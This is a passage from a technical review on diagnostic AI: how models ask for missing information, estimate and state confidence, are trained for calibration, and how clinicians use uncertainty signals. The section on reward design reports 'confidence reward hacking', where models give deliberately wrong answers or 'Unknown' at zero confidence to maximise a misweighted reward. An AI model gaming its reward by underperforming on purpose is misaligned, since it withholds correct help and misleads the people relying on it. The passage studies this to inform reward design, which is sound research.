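A model that asks for missing information has to judge whether it has enough, choose a useful question, update its estimate after the reply, and stop at the right time. *MoBayes* (2026) makes each step explicit. It keeps a probability for every disease, picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and uses a language model only for the conversation. After a minimum number of turns, it gives a diagnosis as soon as one probability reaches a threshold. If none reaches it within the question limit, the system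 abstains. Most other systems leave some or all of these decisions to the language model.

### MediQ

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns MedQA questions and 140 dermatology cases into consultations between an "expert" model and a simulated patient. The expert sees a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the expert must choose among four drugs. It has to ask questions to learn about her hopelessness and loss of interest in work, which suggest depression.

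In an early version of the simulated patient, GPT-3.5 simply answered questions from the patient's record, and the record supported only 56% of its statements. One unsupported statement was that the patient had started insulin, although the record listed no medication. The final version splits the record into single facts and returns at most two that answer the question, which raised the supported share to 89%.

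At each turn, the expert either asks one question or gives its answer. The researchers compared two approaches to this choice. In one, a plain prompt told the expert to ask or answer. In the other, a separate check had the expert state its confidence as a probability, a yes or no, or a rating on a five-point scale. They also tried asking for a reason and combining repeated judgements. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy.

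| Information available | MedQA questions | Dermatology cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| The same, plus questions (plain prompt) | 42.2% | 45.0% |
| The same, plus questions (best confidence check) | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| Full record | 55.8% | 82.1% |

With the plain prompt, letting the models ask questions lowered their accuracy. They asked nothing in most cases, and some of the questions they did ask were repetitive or impossible to answer from the record. Removing repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MedQA by 5.7 points, so part of the problem was how the model used the replies.

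The best check combined the five-point scale with a reason and three repeated judgements. Li and colleagues report that it closed 51.2% of the gap between performance with the initial information and performance with full information, but the table shows 45% on MedQA and 20% on dermatology for GPT-3.5. These results may also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers tried several confidence thresholds and reported the best.

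Asking the model for a reason mainly improved its questions, rather than its decisions about when to ask. In one example, the model noted that it had no information about the patient's liver, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask better questions. It tests them in MediQ while keeping the confidence check and final decision fixed, so differences in accuracy can be traced to the questions.

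*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, a group of cooperating models, closed a similar share of the gap to full information (52.3%) on a much larger test of 4,421 cases from 20 specialties.

### Answering too early or not at all

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tested the decision to wait separately from the choice of what to ask. They gave eleven models 1,035 cases piece by piece, without the models having to ask for information. In one condition, the models saw the diagnostic question first and were told to wait until they had enough information to answer. In the other, the question came with the last piece. These are the results on the 600 MedQA cases.

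| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |

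The models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. GPT-5-mini usually corrected its early errors as more facts arrived, but a patient who acted on its first answer would not have benefited from the corrections. Laboratory results often triggered an early answer, even though the models were told to wait.

Claude and MedGemma had the opposite problem, leaving 22% and 50% of cases unanswered, respectively, even after seeing all the evidence. Their high accuracy when the question came first must partly reflect these unanswered cases, since MedGemma's accuracy (73.1%) and unanswered share (50.3%) add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of all cases.

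When models received new facts between answers, they changed from a wrong answer to a right one up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but it shows that models can update on evidence, which is different from noticing a mistake unaided.

Preventing early answers doesn't help every model. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which used logic problems rather than medical cases, models had to keep asking questions until they had enough information. This requirement raised Qwen3-30B's rate of gathering enough information by 25.7 percentage points, but made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini.

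### Asking, answering or deferring

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models diagnose a patient, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They used 50 patients from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated cases, and tested each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the patient's facts. They did not tell the models how much was missing. In 137 of the 200 tests, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action.

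Even with the complete record, Qwen requested more information in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests may be reasonable, because a complete DDXPlus record can still leave doubt that a further test would resolve.

The researchers then compared the facts Qwen asked for with facts drawn at random from the same record. With the facts it asked for, Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time, and 65% of those diagnoses were correct. With random facts, it made a diagnosis 57% of the time, and 67% were correct. Asking its own questions may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, though that difference was of borderline significance, and there is no sign that it made the diagnoses more reliable.

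They also compared the three options with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. The counts below come from their reported totals and differences.

| Qwen's result in 200 tests | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask prevented 27 correct diagnoses and only two wrong ones. The test design may explain much of this loss. If Qwen asked for more information about any of the 25 patients with nothing left to reveal, the test ended without a diagnosis. A clinician could have replied that no more information was available and let the model decide.

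### Choosing useful questions

*Hx2Dx* (2026), a test with 1,000 cases derived from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that performance depends mainly on the ability to ask questions that distinguish between competing diagnoses. Asking such questions is harder when a patient has more than one illness, because a finding that confirms one does not rule out another.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) combined the findings of one to four illnesses in each simulated patient and allowed six models up to 20 questions. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right set of illnesses in cases built from DDXPlus.

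| Illnesses | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, asking | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Missing information accounted for most of Gemini's errors when the patient had one illness, but not when the patient had three or four, where even the full record hardly helped. The records contained enough information, since a logistic regression recovered 79% to 99% of the sets of illnesses from them, although it had the advantage of fitting its weights to data of this kind. GPT-5.6 tended to settle on the illness suggested by the opening complaint and keep asking about it. Making it ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

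Other tests grade the questions a model asks. HealthBench has a theme called context-seeking, which *Medmarks* describes as identifying missing key information and seeking the most informative context. For example, if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, a criterion could award points for asking the child's weight. The score would not show whether the model could then calculate the dose, because HealthBench grades only a single reply.

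*KlinikeBench* (2026) grades whole consultations, checking for topics that clinicians consider essential as well as the right diagnosis, so a model that guesses the illness without taking a proper history would lose marks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DiagTrace*, compare a model's consultation with the course documented in a published case report. This comparison could penalise a model for finding a better route than the original doctors did.

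Gathering more information may also help diagnosis more than treatment. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), diagnostic scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in consultations that gathered enough information, while medication safety scores differed by only −0.02 to 0.08. The cases in which models gathered enough information may also have been easier to diagnose, which could explain part of the increase in diagnostic scores.

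### How MedConf scores the evidence

MedConf, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, estimates confidence by comparing what the patient has reported with what the diagnosis would lead a doctor to expect:

1. The model makes a diagnosis from the information so far.
2. A search program retrieves 15 passages about that disease from PubMed, textbooks and other sources.
3. The model turns the passages into a list of expected findings and rates the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak.
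4. It marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted.
5. It writes a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The paper calls the last step "weighted integration", but the method has no numerical weights. Its formula is

C = f(Prompt, S, I, d)

where f is the language model, S is the list of findings, I is the patient's information and d is the diagnosis. The model chooses the score itself after reading the marked list, so the same marks could produce different scores.

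For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the diagnosis is appendicitis and the list has eight items. Nausea (strong) and fever (moderate) are supported, the other six are missing, and the model's score is 30. Fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 for strong, moderate and weak items would give a similar score of 29% (5 out of 17). Four of the missing items require an examination, a blood test, a scan or a clinical scoring system, so with these weights a patient at home could not raise the score above 53%. That limit seems reasonable for appendicitis.

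Other methods gave the same diagnosis higher confidence. Ten of 15 sampled answers were appendicitis (67%), and the model's stated confidence was 60. The average token probability was 76%, which is misleading because the first part of the word, "append", had a probability of only 0.32 and the rest was then almost certain. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 31%, nearly the same as MedConf's score.

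#### Results with partial information

Ren and colleagues tested MedConf against 27 existing methods on 171 DDXPlus patients, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from the MediTOD collection, and 181 MedQA cases. They revealed each case in six stages and measured discrimination (AUROC) and the correlation between confidence and accuracy. For the existing methods, the AUROCs below are the highest in the paper's main comparison, and the correlations are the highest among all 27.

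| Model and cases | AUROC, MedConf | AUROC, best rival | Correlation, MedConf | Correlation, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

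MedConf had the highest AUROC in every row, usually by about 0.05 or less. (Another table in the paper gives 0.772 instead of 0.722 for the first row.) Its correlations were no better overall than those of the best competing methods.

The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Their P values are consistent with a calculation from six points, one for each stage. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information, so any score that also rose steadily would correlate strongly with it. For example, a count of the patient's sentences could have a correlation close to 1 without assessing any diagnosis. A high correlation doesn't show good calibration either, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

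The researchers also used the scores to decide when to stop asking questions in simulated consultations. With MedConf, consultations averaged 17.8 utterances and 36% of the diagnoses were right. With stated confidence, accuracy was the same but consultations averaged 25.0 utterances. With average token probability, they averaged 5.2 utterances and 24% of the diagnoses were right. These lengths depend on the threshold chosen for each score, so a lower threshold for stated confidence might have made its consultations as short as MedConf's. A fairer test would compare accuracy at equal lengths.

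The paper's abstract claims that MedConf remains stable when patients have several illnesses, but none of the reported experiments tests this. The method lists the expected findings for one diagnosis at a time. If a patient has both appendicitis and a urinary infection, the score for appendicitis could be high while the infection goes unnoticed.

A high score also doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, because MedConf checks how complete the evidence is for its chosen diagnosis without scoring the alternatives. Fever, cough, aching muscles and tiredness could match most of the findings expected in influenza, but they fit COVID-19 about as well. To separate the two illnesses, the model would need a finding that is more common in one than in the other, such as a positive test for one of them.

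### Simulated and real patients

Simulated patients let researchers give every model the same case, but they answer unusually well. The patient in MediQ returns facts from a well-organised record. Kesmen and colleagues chose their patient model partly because it did not invent findings. A real patient may mention diarrhoea before anyone asks, deny it out of embarrassment, or not know whether two loose stools count. MediTOD's dialogues are somewhat less artificial, but the doctor had already chosen the questions.

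*MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied simulated patients' education and fluency while keeping the clinical content fixed. All the models diagnosed better-educated patients markedly more accurately, and broken language substantially lowered accuracy. Extending the interview beyond a short consultation barely improved accuracy. A confidence threshold chosen with articulate simulated patients could therefore let through more errors for patients who struggle to describe their symptoms, unless the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

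## Training models to state calibrated confidence or to abstain

Temperature scaling and thresholds work on the scores of a trained model. A developer can also train the model so that the confidence it writes matches how often it is right, or so that it declines questions it would probably get wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning can harm calibration, and most models respond weakly to penalties stated in a prompt. The methods below make accurate confidence part of what the training rewards.

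### Labels from the model's own answers

In the older, supervised approach, a developer asks the model many questions with known answers, marks its replies, and turns the marks into labels. The developer then fine-tunes the model to state a matching confidence with each answer, or to write "I don't know" where it is usually wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lists *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) among the methods that add a confidence to each training example. R-Tuning (2024) is a well-known method of teaching models to refuse.

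A single graded answer is a poor label for whether a model knows something. On four-option questions it knows nothing about, the model would guess right about a quarter of the time, and those questions would be labelled as known. Sampling ten answers and using the share that are correct is better but still rough. If the model has a 25% chance of being right, that share is typically off by about 14 percentage points.

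Training on refusal labels also fixes the confidence threshold below which the model abstains. If the developer substitutes a refusal for every answer that has less than a 50% chance of being right, the model learns a rule that suits cases where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital that wants a 90% threshold for children's morphine doses would have to retrain the model. If the model states its confidence instead, the hospital can choose the threshold after training.

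Both kinds of label become outdated when the model changes, because they describe the model that produced the answers. Suppose a model gets a question about drug interactions right in three of ten attempts, so its label is 30%. If fine-tuning also raises its accuracy to six in ten, the model will have learned to state 30% when 60% would be accurate. A model trained on refusals would decline a question that it can now usually answer. The developer can re-ask all the questions and make new labels, but the next update will make those out of date too.

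### Why a scoring rule works as a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels during training because it grades each answer as the model produces it. The reward must be highest when the stated confidence is accurate, and a proper scoring rule meets this requirement.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so the average penalty is

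p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.27 for 95% and 0.30 for 100%.

The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also has its highest expected value at q = p. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for stating 99% when the true probability is 90% as for stating 59% when it is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about nine times as much as the second, which suits questions where a confident error could be fatal.

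Like the imaginary Model A, a model that always states its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of a(1 − a). If a trained model's Brier score isn't below a(1 − a), its stated confidence is no better overall than that constant.

A reward for correctness alone has no such optimum and never gives "I don't know" a higher score than a guess. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about both training and benchmarks in 2025. They proposed the earlier penalty rule, written with a threshold t, so that a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

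Scoring rules and abstention penalties turn out to be closely related. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' game over many thresholds gives a reward for calibrated confidence. For example, suppose the threshold varies at random with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever q is above it. The average scores are

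right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

The reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. A model that learns to maximise this reward has in effect learned when to answer at every confidence threshold.

### Rewarding only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score to train a model to state its confidence. The model first answers a question, then gives its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The researchers trained a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on unseen TriviaQA questions and on two multiple-choice tests from other fields.

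| Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 | 68.6% → 71.6% |
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 | 50.7% → 51.6% |

The MedQA result is encouraging because the training included no medical question set. Before training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors in its medical answers. AUROC also rose, which would not have happened if the model had only learned to state the same confidence for every answer. A small classifier trained on the same model's internal activity had a slightly lower ECE than the new method on TriviaQA (0.019), but did worse on MedQA, with an ECE of 0.210 and an AUROC of 0.551.

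An AUROC of 0.665 is still modest. Bentegeac and colleagues got 0.73 on MedQA without additional training, using the option letter's token probability in Llama 3.1-8b, a closely related model. The model versions and prompts differ, but a hospital that can read token probabilities may gain little from this kind of training unless it uses medical questions. The researchers didn't report a version trained on MedQA.

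The CommonsenseQA comparison is less reliable. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, the untrained model's accuracy was calculated from about 240 answers, compared with more than 1,200 after training. Many of the untrained model's replies may have been left out because they didn't follow the format.

The method also reduced ECE and raised AUROC on TriviaQA in four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For example, Qwen-2.5-3B's AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.907, although its ECE was still 0.148. The researchers tested only small models because their computing power was limited, and training took seven days on one graphics processor.

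The reward is reliable only if answers are marked correctly. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. By that rule, "type 1 diabetes" would pass when the reference answer is "type 2 diabetes", because two of the three words match. Training on free-text medical answers would need a stricter marking rule, or the model would learn to be confident in such errors.

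### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models for accuracy and calibration together, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

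Such a combination could go wrong. The Brier penalty is 0 for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, so a model might do best by giving answers that are certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward doesn't encourage this. With accurate confidence, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is never negative and rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

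The researchers started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage. They removed some of the necessary passages, leaving many questions with incomplete evidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness, both alone and with a second model trained afterwards to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and science.

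| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. RLCR removed this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by one point.

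On HotpotQA, though, much of the improvement came from matching average confidence to average accuracy. A program that stated 62.1% after every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities were far too high, but they ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR has a clearer advantage on the other tests, where the AUROC for token probability was only 0.60. Even there, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is too large for a patient to rely on the stated percentage, and none of the tests was medical.

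Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers well partly because the model's confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training, though they didn't isolate this effect. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 after RLCR, compared with 0.26 after correctness training. Adding a short supervised stage on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis improved calibration further but significantly reduced accuracy on other subjects.

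#### How the wrong reward teaches wrong answers

The balance between correctness and confidence matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average reward with accurate confidence becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative when p is below 0.5. On hard questions the model then does better by giving a wrong answer, or none, with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and tested whether it happens. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct after training with different rewards on HotpotQA questions with two passages removed. The second column gives the chance of being right below which a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an attempt.

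| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results closely match the theory. With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of the reward-hacking replies contained only "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

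In medicine, the developer may want the model to decline questions it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. But the developer should base that threshold on the harm an error would do, not set it by accident when weighting two terms. The model may also decline easy questions. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty level, although training on correctness alone reached 53% on the easy problems. A reward that scores "Unknown" the same as a wrong diagnosis also does not favor "Unknown" over a wrong diagnosis.

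Rewarding Doubt avoids this problem while using the logarithmic score alone, because its training never rewards or changes the choice of answer. Giving the logarithmic score less weight also helps. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

They also designed rewards that can't be hacked but favour either overconfidence or underconfidence. One of them scores a right answer as q, the model's stated confidence, and a wrong answer as q + ln(1 − q). An error at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with just under 1 point under RLCR. Across the datasets, models trained with rewards that favour lower confidence tended to be less overconfident, as intended. A medical developer might well prefer that bias, but it could reduce accuracy. With the reward described above, accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K problems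 was 33%, a large exception to the researchers' summary that accuracy was "largely similar". The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the questions were again not medical.

Tan and colleagues leave open how to reward a reply when the question lacks necessary information. A developer could treat "not enough information" as the correct answer and train the model to state it with 100% confidence, or could train the model to guess with a confidence near 0. The first reply is more useful to a patient who has left out a symptom, because it can lead to a follow-up question. Training a model to give it requires data with labels for the questions that lack information.

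### Medical image questions

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) applied confidence training to medicine. They fine-tuned two small models that read images, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, which covers X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and other images.

Each question appeared in four versions, pairing the original or a black image with the original or altered answer options. For each version, the researchers sampled ten answers from the untrained model and used the share that were correct as the target confidence. One part of the training penalised the distance between stated confidence and that target, as in the Brier score. Another part compared versions of the same question, so that if blacking out the image reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, stated confidence should also fall by 50 points. The training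 addresses a fault seen in MedGemma, which described a photograph of a retina when shown a black image.

The table shows results before and after training, which did not use PMC-VQA or MedXpertQA. The last column gives the Brier score of a program that always states the trained model's accuracy on that test as its confidence.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier, trained | Brier, constant |
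|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 58.7% → 66.0% | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.567 → 0.884 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 48.8% → 49.0% | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.517 → 0.703 | 0.216 | 0.250 |
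| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 19.8% → 19.4% | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.501 → 0.487 | 0.278 | 0.156 |

After training, MedGemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better on OmniMedVQA, but its ECE got slightly worse. The trained model was underconfident: its stated confidence averaged 72% on right answers and 32% on wrong ones, or about 64% overall, although it was right 80.5% of the time. The better separation was worth the slightly worse ECE because recalibration could correct most of the underconfidence while preserving the ranking of answers by confidence.

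Stale labels may explain part of the caution, because the targets came from the untrained model and accuracy then rose by ten points. Another cause is a term that pulls confidence towards 50%, which the researchers added to keep the model from collapsing to extreme values. For MedGemma, this term had four times the weight of the Brier term. With only these two terms, the ideal confidence would be 60% for an answer that is always right and 40% for one that is always wrong. The comparison between versions of each question counteracts this by spreading the scores out. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.736.

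The tendency towards 50% confidence also makes the low ECEs on PMC-VQA less impressive, because both models answered nearly half of those questions correctly. A program that always stated 50% would have an ECE of 0.037 for MedGemma's answers and 0.010 for Qwen2-VL's, both lower than the trained models' ECEs. Qwen2-VL's Brier score and AUROC show that it still learned something useful on this dataset, but MedGemma's gain over a constant confidence is small.

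On MedXpertQA, a much harder test that requires several steps of clinical reasoning, ECE fell by more than half in both models, but the AUROCs remained at chance. Both Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. The models had learned to state lower confidence on difficult questions in general, without learning which of their answers were wrong.

Senoglu and colleagues also simulated a system that shows a recommendation only when confidence is at least 6 out of 10. Out of every 100 OmniMedVQA questions, the trained MedGemma made 71 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones. Since it was right on 80.5% of all questions, the 26 answers it withheld must have included about 16 errors and 10 right answers. Withholding them scores better than answering everything if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.6 of the credit for a right answer. On MedXpertQA,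 the same cut-off reduced wrong recommendations from 76 to 25 per 100 questions. Confidence there distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.514), so the reduction came from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing them well. Declining every MedXpertQA question would have scored better still unless the penalty for an error was very small.

Training worked much better when the training questions were similar to the test questions. MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.926 after training on similar questions, but 0.728 after training on PMC-VQA. Confidence training can also make answers less accurate. The full method penalizes drifting from the original model's answers, and without that penalty MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell from 46% to 31%.

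### Confidence as part of a diagnostic argument

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained models to write out a whole diagnostic argument, of which confidence is one part. They adapted the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which a claim needs evidence, a reason why the evidence supports it, answers to objections, and a qualifier that states how certain it is. The training had three stages:

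1. The model learns to extract the facts of a case and rank the possible diagnoses.
2. It learns to justify the leading diagnosis and rule out the others.
3. It learns to give a final diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence, the remaining uncertainty and any missing information.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote candidate arguments, a language model rated them, and the smaller model learned to imitate the best ones. Training did not use a scoring rule. The confidence levels in the training examples were for DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses, so they don't necessarily match a much weaker model's chance of being right. The smaller model could still learn from them which kinds of cases are difficult.

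The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct five times on each of 50 published cases. They compared it with a version trained on the same complete arguments in a single stage. The table shows accuracy at each confidence level, with the share of answers at that level in brackets.

| Version | Low | Medium | High | Wrong with high confidence, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 28.5% (32.8%) | 33.4% (40.4%) | 35.2% (26.8%) | 17.4% |
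| Three stages | 14.3% (44.4%) | 43.8% (38.4%) | 82.2% (17.2%) | 3.1% |

Confident errors fell from 17.4% with the single-stage version to 3.1% with the three-stage version, partly because the model used "high" less often. If the three-stage version had used "high" for 17.2% of its answers but had still been only 35.2% accurate on them, confident errors would have fallen to 11.1%. The rest of the improvement came from assigning "high" to answers that were more often correct. The three confidence levels also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably, with an AUROC of roughly 0.77, compared with 0.53 for the single-stage version.

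However, the three-stage version gave high confidence only 43 times, and with five runs per case, those answers could come from as few as nine patients. "Accuracy" is an average of marks from 1 to 5, rescaled to a percentage, so a partly right diagnosis counts as partly wrong and the 3.1% is not a simple count of errors. The 17.4% comes from another fine-tuned version, so the fall shows the benefit of training in stages, not how the original model's confidence changed.

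## What clinicians and patients do with uncertainty signals

A confidence score helps a patient only if a clinician who sees a low score checks the answer, or a patient who reads "I'm not sure" looks elsewhere or calls a doctor. The score is useful if it prompts these checks mainly on wrong answers and they correct enough errors to justify the time they take. If a doctor would examine a feverish baby whatever the chatbot replied, even a well-calibrated score makes no difference.

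### How far a score shifts the odds

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its likelihood ratio. For a confidence score, this ratio is the share of right answers that get the score divided by the share of wrong answers that get it. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the score, as in the earlier recalibration example. In the MedQA test by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so the odds before seeing the score are about 8 to 1. In the table, "high" and "low" mean above and below the best cut-off for each score.

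| GPT-4o's score | Likelihood ratio | Odds of being right | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High token probability | 0.79 / 0.13 = 6.1 | 49 to 1 | 98% |
| High stated confidence | 0.66 / 0.26 = 2.5 | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Low stated confidence | 0.34 / 0.74 = 0.46 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| Low token probability | 0.21 / 0.87 = 0.24 | 2 to 1 | 66% |

A low token probability cuts the odds that an answer is right by three-quarters, yet most of the answers it flags are still right. Right answers are so common that the fifth of them that are flagged outnumber the flagged wrong answers, even though nearly all wrong answers are flagged. Most flagged answers would be wrong only if the likelihood ratio of a low score were below about 0.12.

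When a model is more accurate, more of its flagged answers are right, which makes it harder for clinicians to keep checking them carefully. If a model is right 97% of the time and its low scores have the same likelihood ratio of 0.24, 89% of its flagged answers are right. A clinician who finds nothing wrong with about nine in ten flagged answers may start approving them without reading them.

The ratio also determines how long it takes to find each error. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer recognises every error, finding one takes about 15 minutes with flags based on GPT-4o's token probability and about 24 minutes with flags based on its stated confidence.

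The weaker the confidence signal, the more right answers a model must withhold to reach a given error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% of the answers given means discarding 52% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the model would withhold about 620, including about 390 right ones.

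### Hedges in medical answers for the public

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedges in AI answers to medical questions. They recruited 404 online workers in the United States, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing wrote the AI answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that it got four right and four wrong.

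One group saw no AI answers, and another saw them without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

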